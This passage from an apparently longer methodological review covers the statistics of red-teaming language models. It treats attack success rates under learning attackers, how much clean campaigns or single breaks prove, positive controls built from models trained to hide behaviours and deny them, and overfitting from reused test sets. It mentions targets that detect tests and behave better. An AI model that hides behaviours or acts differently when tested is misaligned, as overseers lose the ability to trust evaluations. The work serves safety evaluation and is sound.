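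The average success rate and the correlation are not enough to calculate the chance of a clean campaign, which also depends on how low the success rate falls in the attacker's unlucky campaigns. One shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the formula for independent cases. Kaur calls this a rough heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which draws each campaign's success rate from a smooth curve with the right average and correlation. For the original model, with an average of 27.5 percent and a ρ of 0.59, the shortcut gives a 58 percent chance of a clean campaign and the beta-binomial gives 31 percent, but the true figure is 0.4 percent. The beta-binomial figure is too high because its curve includes many campaigns with success rates near zero, whereas the original model has none below 5 percent.

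### What one campaign still measures

A long campaign still measures something precisely, even when every result depends on the earlier ones. Let pₜ be the chance that the attack succeeds on case t, given everything that happened before it, including what is in the attacker's memory. In the two-state model, pₜ is 80 percent if the attacker has the strategy and 5 percent if it doesn't.

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the surprise in each result is the result minus pₜ. The next surprise averages zero, however the campaign has gone so far. A shared lesson can make the results run high or low together, but not the surprises, because pₜ already includes the lesson. Mathematicians call a running total of such surprises a martingale.

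The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits how far that total can drift. For m cases, the probability that the average surprise exceeds ε in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|observed rate − average of the pₜ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

For 100 cases and a δ of 0.05, the margin is 0.136. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a paper about testing explanations of neural networks, gives a bound of the same width for independent tests, so dependence does not widen this margin. The margin is wider than a Wilson interval's because the inequality uses only the fact that each result lies between 0 and 1.

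An attacker that succeeds on 80 of 100 cases therefore had an average chance of success during that campaign of between 66 and 94 percent. One that succeeds on 5 had an average chance of at most 19 percent. Neither range contains 27.5 percent, nor does it have to, because each covers only the campaign that actually ran, with the ideas the attacker happened to find. The attacker starts again in the next campaign and may find different ideas, and the bound can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

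The rule of three also holds for the campaign that ran. The product of the terms (1 − pₜ) replaces (1 − p)ⁿ, and it drops below 5 percent once the chances pₜ add up to about 3. A martingale argument extends this to the case where each chance depends on previous results. So 300 failures in a row still put the average chance during that campaign below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That conclusion is correct for a campaign in which the attacker never found the strategy, but it doesn't apply to campaigns in general.

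Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this mistake can produce a false safety certificate. Their test checks whether an AI agent succeeds on more than half its tasks. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and issues a certificate if the stake reaches 20. As long as the chance of success on each task is at most 50 percent regardless of earlier results, the test issues a false certificate at most 5 percent of the time. If one coin flip decides all the tasks, the average success rate is still 50 percent, but the agent earns a certificate half the time, because eight successes in a row raise the stake above 25. The guarantee doesn't apply here because once the first task succeeds, the chance of success on each later task is 100 percent.

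The 0.136 margin also holds only if the number of cases is fixed in advance. A team that watches the results and stops as soon as the attacker breaks through needs a bound that holds at every possible stopping point. Asiaee's simplest method divides the permitted error probability δ among those points, assigning 6δ/(π²n²) to a stop after n cases. At 100 cases, this widens the margin from 0.136 to 0.26.

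### When the attacker chooses the next case

The two-state model assumes that the attacker finds its strategy right away. If discovery takes time, the ASR mixes the attacker's success rates before and after discovery, in proportions that depend partly on how many cases the evaluator included. Suppose the attacker succeeds on 5 percent of cases before discovery and 80 percent afterwards. If it finds the strategy after 10 of 100 cases, its expected ASR is 72.5 percent. If it takes 60 cases, the expected ASR is 35 percent. With the same delay of 60 cases but a list of 1,000, it is 75.5 percent.

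The order of the list also affects results for individual cases, because the attacker applies what it learned from earlier requests to later ones. A category of harm can look safer than another simply because its cases came first. Shuffling the list for every campaign would even out this effect across categories on average, but the effect would remain within each campaign.

A larger distortion occurs when the attacker can choose which cases to attempt and which to skip. If half the possible cases are easy, with a 60 percent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 percent rate, the average over all cases is 35 percent. An attacker that learns which cases are easy and picks them 90 percent of the time will succeed in 55 percent of its attempts. Asiaee describes the same problem in interpretability research, noting that when earlier failures influence which tests are run, a plain average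 estimates the mean of the wrong population.

The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each result by how often its case should have come up, divided by how often the attacker chose it. In the example, an easy success counts as 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a hard success counts as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The expected score is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 5, which is 35 percent again. This works only if the evaluator knows the probability of each choice and no case has a probability of zero. Asiaee ensures this by drawing some tests from the original population, which also limits the weights. If a fifth of the tests come from that population, no weight can exceed 5, but in the simplest version of the method the margin of error is five times as wide.

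Weighting corrects for which cases the attacker chose, but not for when it attempted them. With a persistent attacker, the weighted average covers the whole population of cases at each stage of the attacker's learning, so it doesn't estimate what the fully trained attacker would achieve. A bandit such as the one built by Zymet and colleagues, which scores its options and draws one at random, could in principle record the probabilities needed for the weights. Those probabilities are much harder to obtain when a language model like GPT-Red chooses its next scenario in free text.

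### Counting attempts or cases

Learning also makes two common ways of calculating an ASR give different results. *Cortex* defines an attempt-pooled rate, which divides all successes by all attempts, and a case-weighted rate, which averages the success rates of the individual cases. The two agree when every case gets the same number of attempts. With persistent attackers, the number often varies because they stop once they succeed, and they succeed sooner as they learn.

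An attacker that gets up to ten attempts per case might fail every attempt on the first 10 cases, then discover a strategy that breaks each of the remaining 90 on the first try. The pooled success rate would be 47 percent (90 of 190 attempts), while the case-weighted rate would be 90 percent. The pooled rate is lower because more than half of the attempts came before the attacker found the strategy. It is biased upward instead if the attacker keeps returning to cases it can already break, since those cases then account for most of the attempts.

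Readers can't always convert published figures from one unit to another. Kaur examines Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response rated worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The 95 percent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses. In one of the four cases about half the responses were bad, so responses to the same prompt were clearly correlated.

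Evaluators also often want the chance of at least one success in k tries. When they have n recorded attempts on a case, c of them successful, they can use the estimate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain a success. It works for independent tries with a constant chance of success, because then any k of the recorded attempts could equally well have been a fresh set of k.

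When an attacker learns from earlier attempts, the order of the attempts matters. Suppose it always fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt, using what it learned from the failures. A formula that ignores order gives a 50 percent chance of success within five tries, since half of all sets of five drawn from the ten attempts include the tenth. But a fresh search limited to five tries would never succeed.

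The shorter formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ fails across cases for a similar reason. With p at 27.5 percent, it gives a 96 percent chance of at least one success in ten cases. In the two-state model the true chance is 58 percent, because an unlucky campaign tends to fail on all ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect without any learning. As they made a model's answers more random, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20 percent except at the most extreme settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose. Many prompts that had almost no chance of success now had a small one, which becomes large over 49 responses. The chance of at least one success can't be calculated from an average success rate alone when the odds differ between prompts or campaigns.

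### Is a campaign one trial?

One answer to these problems is Kaur's rule that a whole campaign counts as a single trial, since the probes within it are neither independent nor alike. Kaur argues that counting the probes separately inflates the sample size by the length of the campaign and is the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the statistics in their own favor.

For predictions about the attacker's next campaign, this is nearly right. In the two-state model, 100 cases carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so counting them separately overstates the sample size by a factor of about 60. The factor would be the full 100 only if ρ were 1. The 1.7 is a little above 1 because a campaign's success rate carries slightly more information than a single success or failure. All 100 results depend on one hidden event, and once the first few cases have shown whether it happened,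 the rest add little information about how often it happens. Kaur makes a parallel argument about the target. If a model detects that it is under test and adopts a single policy for the whole test, more cases can reveal more about that policy but not about how the model behaves elsewhere.

For the campaign that ran, though, counting it as one trial is too strict. The Azuma-Hoeffding margin is 0.136 after 100 cases and 0.043 after 1,000, but after a single case it would be wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. A developer can learn a good deal from the extra cases about how the target held up against the attacker as it was that day, which helps in deciding whether a weakness needs urgent repair. Kaur's rule and the Azuma-Hoeffding bound are compatible because the rule applies to the average over campaigns that might have happened, while the bound applies to the average chance within the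 campaign that did.

Kaur's rule can also waste information when lessons carry over only weakly. With a ρ of 0.05, 100 cases are worth about 17 independent ones, but the rule treats them as one trial. However, nobody can determine ρ from one campaign. An attacker that succeeds steadily on 80 percent of cases might do so in every campaign, in which case ρ is 0 and the binomial error bar is fine. Or this campaign might be one of only 30 percent that go this well. The results would look the same either way. A jump in the success rate partway through would show that the attacker learned something, but not how often it would learn it in other campaigns. Without repeated campaigns, counting one campaign as one trial is the safer choice for any claim about what the attacker will do next.

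Two campaigns by the same attacker model aren't fully independent even if each starts fresh, because they share the model's training and any frozen library, and often the list of test cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when two instances of one model worked on the same task, both failed on 90.0 percent of the tasks where at least one did. Their failures were less strongly associated when one instance was replaced with a different model. One agent was handing its work to the other, which may explain part of the overlap, but the association also appeared between agents that never saw each other's output. Repeating a campaign with new random seeds measures how much results vary by chance for that attacker on those cases, but it can't reveal a weakness that the attacker's model tends to miss every time.

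Readers of published safety reports usually can't make any of these corrections. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures on frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine included the information about dependence needed to interpret the figures.

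## How much a clean result or a single break proves

For many decisions, whether the attacker ever succeeded matters more than the exact success rate. A break (at least one successful attack) shows that a failure exists. People usually treat a clean result as evidence that failures are rare, but that is a claim about a rate, which is much harder to support than the existence of a failure.

### What a break proves

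If an attacker succeeds on case 100 only because of what it learned from the first 99, that success still proves the system can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and leave it out of their criticism of attack success rates.

The break has to be genuine. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a campaign of 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one false success. Repeating the attack in a fresh conversation catches most random errors. But a judge that misreads a certain kind of reply will misread it again, so a person should check the reply too. Kaur puts the weight of a reproduced break at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the whole procedure reports a break that isn't real. If ε is 1 percent and the procedure reliably finds the harmful output when the model can produce it, the finding is 100 times as likely from a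 model that can produce the output as from one that can't.

A single break shows little about how often a model breaks. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any attack method. When each model gave only its single most predictable reply, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When replies were sampled more randomly, 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. Even Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be judge errors, since 10,000 replies give the judge many chances to make one. If most are real, all five models break for anyone who asks often enough, so a break alone can't show which is safest.

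A single break can even be evidence that failures are rare. Suppose 520 independent prompts produce exactly one harmful reply, and the harm rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent. The higher rate would produce 5.2 harmful replies on average and the lower one 2.6, so seeing only one favors the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. A clean result would favor it by a factor of about 14. Both results therefore support the lower rate, although Kaur describes this as a clean result outweighing an observed failure. The two results support different rates when harm is rarer. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a clean result still favors the lower rate, but one harmful reply favors the higher rate by a factor of 1.5.

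### When a clean result counts as evidence

Software engineers face the same problem with fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to expose its faults. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes asking a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices what a run without findings proves. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the decision rested mostly on the individual researcher's experience.

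Kaur offers a calculation instead. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure breaks the system if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the system is acceptable. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the ratio is 1/9, so even odds become 1 to 9 and the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 50 to 10 percent. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds. This clean campaign provides 3.17 bits.

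| Test | Clean if unsafe | Clean if acceptable | Evidence from a clean result | Chance unsafe after a clean result | Chance unsafe after a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 59% | 77% | 0.38 bits | 44% | 64% |
| One campaign, q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 3.17 bits | 10% | 90% |
| One campaign, q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.85 | 10% | 15% | 0.58 bits | 40% | 51% |
| One campaign, q₁ = 0.999, q₀ = 0.9 | 0.1% | 10% | 6.64 bits | 1% | 53% |

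The last two columns assume a 50 percent starting chance that the system is unsafe. The rates in the first three rows are Kaur's illustrative figures, not measurements of any real attacker. For the fixed prompts, "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and "acceptable" means 1 in 2,000.

The second and third rows have the same success rate against an unsafe system, but a clean result provides more than five times as much evidence of safety in the second. The attacker in the third row breaks almost everything, so a single failure is mostly luck. An attack success rate is at best an estimate of q₁, and Kaur argues that q₁ alone can't distinguish these two attackers.

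The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how many times likelier an acceptable system is to produce one than an unsafe system is. Kaur writes that it depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀, but the fourth row, with a much stronger attacker, shows that this isn't quite right. The gap there is only about 0.1, compared with 0.8 in the second row, yet a clean result is worth twice as many bits. The fourth test's serious drawback is that nine out of ten acceptable systems fail it, and a failure leaves the developer about as uncertain as before.

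Matching the 3.17 bits from one campaign would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. This comparison slightly favors the campaign, because the prompts have to separate two harm rates that differ only by a factor of two. For an attacker making independent random tries to have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rates would have to differ by a factor of about 22. At that difference, the 520 prompts would yield 0.72 bits, still far fewer than the campaign's 3.17.

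How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the system is unsafe must fall to 1 in 100 before release. A developer who starts from even odds would need three clean campaigns of the kind in the second row, twelve of the kind in the third, or 9,204 fixed prompts.

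### Fewer trials but stronger ones

A persistent attacker's whole campaign counts as one trial, so it provides fewer independent trials than a reset attacker, though each may provide more evidence. A reset attacker might work through 100 independent cases and succeed on each with a probability of 2 percent if the system is unsafe and 1 percent if it is acceptable. It would break the unsafe system at least once in 87 percent of runs and the acceptable one in 63 percent, so a clean run would provide about 1.5 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable.

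If memory gives this attacker a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1, its single trial provides more than twice as much evidence as the reset attacker's hundred. But memory could also make the attacker better at breaking both systems. If q₁ rose to 0.95 and q₀ to 0.90, a clean campaign would provide only 1 bit of evidence.

Which of these happens probably depends on what the attacker learns. Learning about a serious weakness that only unsafe systems have would raise q₁ alone, while learning a trick that gets a borderline answer out of any model would raise both. The experiments on PIMiner, Genesis and JailbreakSkill showed that memory raises success rates. But they tested ordinary models that nobody had classified as safe or unsafe beforehand, so they can't show whether memory makes a clean result more informative.

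Repeating the campaign adds less evidence than the formula suggests if the attacker has a blind spot. Five independent clean campaigns at 0.9 and 0.1 would be worth 15.85 bits. Suppose instead that the attacker's underlying model has a 5 percent chance of being unable to find the unsafe system's weakness, however often it restarts, and that it otherwise succeeds in about 95 percent of campaigns. The overall q₁ is still 0.9, and the first clean campaign is still worth 3.17 bits. But all five together are worth only about 3.6 bits, because after the first few clean campaigns, a blind spot is by far the most likely reason an unsafe system would keep passing. A different attacker would be much more useful than a sixth campaign by the same one.

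### Measuring q₁ with a positive control

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample known to contain whatever the test is meant to detect. In red teaming, it is a system with a known weakness, and the share of campaigns that break it is an estimate of q₁. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often campaigns break them.

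The developer has to measure q₁ for the procedure it used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results can change significantly with the makeup of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that show how this could work. Each is a Llama model trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator examined each model in 16 separate runs and ended every run with ten guesses about the behavior. The investigator's success rate serves as q₁, although it measures identifying the behavior rather than triggering it.

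With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, in which a second model wrote varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. The rate was 86.6 percent on the group of models where that tool worked best, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to audit. Even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, a clean run would provide 0.63, 1.25 or 2.90 bits of evidence at these three rates. A developer could make its clean results look much stronger by building a control that is easy to audit.

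How much a clean result proves also depends on the weakness being tested. With chat access alone, the investigator identified a behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. A clean run would therefore provide up to 4 bits of evidence against the first behavior and 0.45 against the second. When Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the deference in 41 runs but the animal-welfare behavior in only 37. A red team has no single q₁, and a control built around one weakness may be a poor guide to others.

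Running the control only a few times leaves q₁ very uncertain. If an attacker breaks the control in 9 of 10 independent campaigns, the 95 percent Wilson interval for q₁ runs from about 60 to 98 percent. With q₀ at 0.1, a clean campaign against the real target could then provide anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 bits of evidence. Kaur also warns that the control will overstate q₁ if the real target recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

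### Why q₀ is harder to estimate

To estimate q₀, an evaluator needs a system already known to be acceptable, but evaluators usually run the test to find out whether a system is acceptable. If the attacker breaks the reference system, people may reasonably doubt that it was acceptable. Unless someone decides beforehand how much failure is tolerable, every break will count as proof that the reference was a bad choice.

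Kaur addresses this by using an upper limit for q₀, which gives a lower limit for the evidence. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is at most 0.5, a clean campaign is worth at least 2.3 bits. One way to get such a limit would be to attack the best-defended system available. If that system is somewhat worse than acceptable, the attacker will probably break it more often than an acceptable one, so the estimate of q₀ will be too high and the evidence will be understated.

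The error goes the other way if the reference system is safe only because it is unhelpful. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model can do well in red teaming by refusing every sensitive request, including legitimate ones. An attacker would rarely break such a reference, so q₀ would look low and a clean result against a more helpful target would look stronger than it is. The reference should therefore be about as helpful as the target.

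### Can learning attackers measure rare harms?

The number of fixed prompts needed grows as 1/p as the harm rate p falls. Kaur calculates that 100,000 independent prompts couldn't halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur considers whether an adaptive attacker could avoid this growth the most important open question about the result.

Earlier results from simulated robots are partly encouraging. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor on the failures of weaker, earlier versions of an agent and used it to choose test situations for the final version. Random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a crash in a driving simulator, while testing guided by the predictor took 5. Making a simulated humanoid fall took 110,000 episodes with random testing and 33 with the predictor.

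Estimating the failure rate was harder than finding a failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time, the learned tester needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. Those are reductions of 14 and 34 times, compared with median reductions of 198 and 3,100 times for finding a single failure. Estimation is harder because it has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. The reduction was larger for the humanoid, where failures were rarer. This suggests that the number of episodes needed may grow more slowly than 1/p, where p is the failure rate, but two different tasks aren't enough to establish that.

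The method also assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues tried a simpler tester that replayed situations where the agent had failed during training. None of these situations made one humanoid agent fail, but it could still fall, so a clean result from that tester would have been falsely reassuring.

Angell and colleagues similarly reduced the number of samples needed for language models. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In theory, a perfectly chosen altered model would need only one reply, so the number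 of replies needed doesn't have to grow as 1/p.

A method's efficiency depends heavily on how well it guides the search. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and repeatedly copied promising partial replies, dividing each one's statistical weight among its copies. The estimated harm rate is unbiased however the method picks replies to copy. For a harm rate of about 1 in 100,000, their best version was roughly twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but a version guided only by a toxicity score was less than half as efficient.

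Both language-model methods estimate the harm rate for a fixed request, while red-team attackers search over requests. This is a big limitation of the methods because the harm rate can depend heavily on wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword one request 25 times without trying to attack, the worst version raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. An attacker that writes freely can find such wordings, but nobody knows how often ordinary users would write them, so its successes can't be weighted to give a harm rate. Learning attackers may well make q₁ high even for rare harms, which would make a clean campaign strong evidence, but they don't measure how rare those harms are in normal use.

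When an attacker learns, it is also harder to know when to stop testing. The operator of a fuzzer that doesn't learn can estimate the remaining risk from the number of program behaviors that have appeared exactly once. If 20 behaviors have appeared exactly once in 1,000 inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new one is about 2 percent, and if no error has appeared yet, the chance that it reveals an error is no higher. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that a learning fuzzer's chance of finding a given error rises during the campaign. An engineer who stops when the usual estimate looks low enough may have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk that low. The operator of a persistent red-team attacker could make the same mistake if the attacker finds nothing for a long time before it learns what it needs.

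### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for using attack success rates to decide whether one system is safer than another. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

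When an attacker has memory, whether a comparison between systems is coherent depends on where that memory came from. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks tuned on the target itself from attacks developed elsewhere and transferred. Zymet and colleagues' bandit, for example, did much worse against Llama-3-70B when it had trained on Mistral-7B than when it had trained on Llama-3-70B. If a developer tested two equally vulnerable systems with a library of attacks built on the first, the second could look much safer.

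Using the same frozen library on both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that identical procedures are neither sufficient nor necessary for valid measurement in general. For example, measuring toxic speech in English and French requires different procedures but a shared definition. Similarly, an attacker could start with an empty memory on each system and get the same number of cases and attempts to learn from. It would build two different libraries, but both rates would describe what that attacker can achieve from scratch on a given budget.

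A comparison made at one budget may not hold at another. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when only a few replies were sampled, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each. An attacker's memory could cause similar reversals if one system resists the attacker's first ideas well but has a weakness that the attacker can keep exploiting after finding it.

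Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite published results in which the attack success rate was 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64 percent against Haiku and 36 percent against Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge. Memory could make this problem worse, because an attacker that saves whatever the judge rewards also saves attacks that were wrongly counted as successes. These false successes may become more common as the campaign goes on. An attacker reset between test cases wouldn't accumulate them, so comparing the two would exaggerate the benefit of memory.

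An attacker that chooses its own cases can also exploit bad test cases. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test set and found only one that a model clearly could not answer without violating OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A bandit that returns to whatever succeeds would favor prompts like these, and its success rate would rise even if the target did nothing unsafe.

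## What the theory of adaptive data analysis says about reused tests

Red-teamers usually try an attack on a set of test cases, look at the score, change the attack and run it on the same cases again. Developers do the same with their defences. The first score is a fair estimate of how the attack would do on fresh cases of the same kind, but the tenth may not be, because the team used the earlier scores in choosing the attack it is now measuring.

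The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes it in general form. An analyst has n random samples from an unknown population and wants to know various averages over that population, such as the share of cases on which an attack would succeed. The analyst asks for one average at a time and sees an estimate before choosing the next. Dwork and colleagues asked how many averages the analyst can estimate accurately in this way from n samples.

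If the analyst writes down all the questions in advance, the same data can answer a huge number of them accurately. With 95 percent confidence, 500 samples put a single answer within 6 percentage points of the truth, and 1,000 answers all within about 10 points. When each question can depend on earlier answers, that guarantee no longer holds, and plain sample averages can be badly wrong once the number of questions approaches the number of samples.

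### A high score without skill

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a simple example from machine-learning competitions. The organizer has a list of hidden yes-or-no labels. Contestants submit guesses for the whole list and see what share they got right. A contestant who knows nothing can still climb the leaderboard:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50 percent.
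3. For each label, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

With 4,000 labels, the kept lists score about 50.6 percent on average. The extra 0.6 points are luck, but each kept list was lucky on these 4,000 labels, and the majority vote combines their small gains. After 500 random lists, the vote gets about 58 percent of the labels right, but it would get half of any other labels right. The best single list of the 500 would have scored only about 52 percent.

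Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's advantage grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of lists and n is the number of labels. Picking the best list gains only about √(log k / n). They also ran the attack on a simulated competition that used 4,000 labels for the leaderboard and had 8,000 others. The leaderboard score kept rising while the score on the other labels stayed near 50 percent.

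An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), a simulated analyst builds a classifier from data that contain no signal. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and keeps another 10,000 aside as a holdout set for checking. Each example has 10,000 attributes of random noise and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in both sets with the same sign, then picks the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The classifier is a vote of those 500 attributes.

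No classifier can beat 50 percent on new data of this kind, but this one scored over 63 percent on both the training set and the holdout set, averaged over 100 runs. Each chosen attribute predicts only about 50.6 percent of the holdout labels, but the vote combines 500 of these small chance correlations. The analyst used the holdout set in only two steps, first to check the attributes and then to score the result. The way the analyst chose the attributes guaranteed that the training and holdout scores would agree closely, so their agreement is not as reassuring as it would normally be.

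### Counting the bits of feedback

The possible error in a reused test score depends on how much the analyst has learned about the sample. Dwork and colleagues bound this error by counting the possible answers. Suppose a red team tests versions of an attack on n cases and receives a total of b bits of feedback, or b yes-or-no answers, before choosing a final version. There are at most 2ᵇ different sequences of feedback, so the team could have chosen at most 2ᵇ different attacks.

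For any one attack chosen in advance, the chance that its measured success rate is more than ε away from its true rate is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This is the same inequality that gave the margin for a single campaign, applied to independent cases. The chance that it happens to at least one of the 2ᵇ attacks is at most 2ᵇ times larger. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

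With 500 cases and a δ of 0.05, the margins are:

| Feedback before the final score | Bits | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.06 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 0.10 |
| Ten exact scores | about 90 | 0.26 |
| One list showing which cases succeeded | 500 | 0.59 |

An exact score on 500 cases can take 501 values, so it carries about nine bits of information. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 possible attacks, so they reduce accuracy about as much as 1,000 questions written down in advance. *VERSE* (2026), which applies this kind of bound to an AI system that rewrites the software around an agent, notes that returning full transcripts would reveal far more than scores or yes-or-no answers. Red teams usually read the transcripts to learn why an attack failed, which makes the bound too wide to guarantee anything for them.

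The bound holds regardless of the analyst's honesty or skill, but only if the test meets several conditions. The cases must be independent draws from the population the team wants to know about. If the 500 prompts contain as much repetition as the worst case that Llewellyn and colleagues estimated, they are equivalent to only about 90 independent ones, and the margin rises from 6 to about 14 points before any reuse. The number and format of the answers must also be fixed in advance. The final attack must be frozen before final scoring, because an attacker that keeps learning during the test uses a different attack on each case.

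The feedback must also be the team's only source of information about the cases. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, warn that a language model may have memorized parts of the test data in training, which would bypass any limit on feedback. This is a concern for public sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench. A developer who reads the prompts before designing a filter also bypasses the limit.

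The bound is also a worst case, since it allows for an analyst who uses every bit in the most harmful way possible. Most of what a red team learns from a score is probably true of fresh cases too. With a margin of 0.59, the score could be off by that much, but the bound gives no reason to expect an error that large.

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, count the bits needed to describe the final model instead of the bits of feedback. The description must be enough for an expert who has learned nothing since the test set was created to reproduce the result. If k bits are enough, k can replace b in the formula, however many tests led to that design. Arora and Zhang estimated that 426 bits were enough to describe ResNet-152, an image classifier, to an expert who already knew an earlier network. With 50,000 test images, its measured error of 4.49 percent then implied a true error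 of at most 7.39 percent.

Red-team test sets are too small to benefit much from this. At ten bits per word, one of the rates Arora and Zhang use for English, a ten-word strategy gives a margin of 27 points on 500 cases. If PIMiner were scored with its full 20,000 characters of notes on the cases that produced them, a margin of 10 points would require about 700,000 cases at one bit per character. Most of the notes are surely general advice and not peculiarities of the cases, but the formula counts both the same way.

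### Adding noise

Making the answers less exact can keep a test set reliable for more questions. The technique comes from differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy under which replacing any one item in the data barely changes the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs can learn about the data as a whole but almost nothing about individual items. Dwork and colleagues proved that this also prevents overfitting, because overfitting requires learning what is peculiar to the sample. With exact averages, the number of adaptive questions that n samples can answer grows roughly as n. Adding independent random noise to each answer raises that growth to roughly n².

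Thresholdout, the method that Dwork and colleagues tested in their no-signal experiment, lets the analyst use the training set freely but reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each question, Thresholdout compares the training average with the holdout average. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

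With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from overfitting to the holdout set, and the accuracy Thresholdout reported was within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes had a real but weak connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection didn't depend on hiding all useful information.

Dwork and colleagues used less strict settings in these experiments than their proof requires. The proven guarantee is useless at the size of a red-team test. Suppose a team asks 100 questions, fewer than ten of them overfit, and it wants every answer to be within 10 points with 95 percent confidence. The Thresholdout theorem requires about 14 million holdout cases, while using a fresh set for every question would take about 41,500 in total. If the team heard only yes or no each time and stopped after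 ten yeses, about 1,900 cases would be enough, based on a count of the possible sequences of answers. Adding noise helps by slowing the growth in required cases as the number of questions gets very large, and red-team test sets are far too small for that to matter.

### The Ladder

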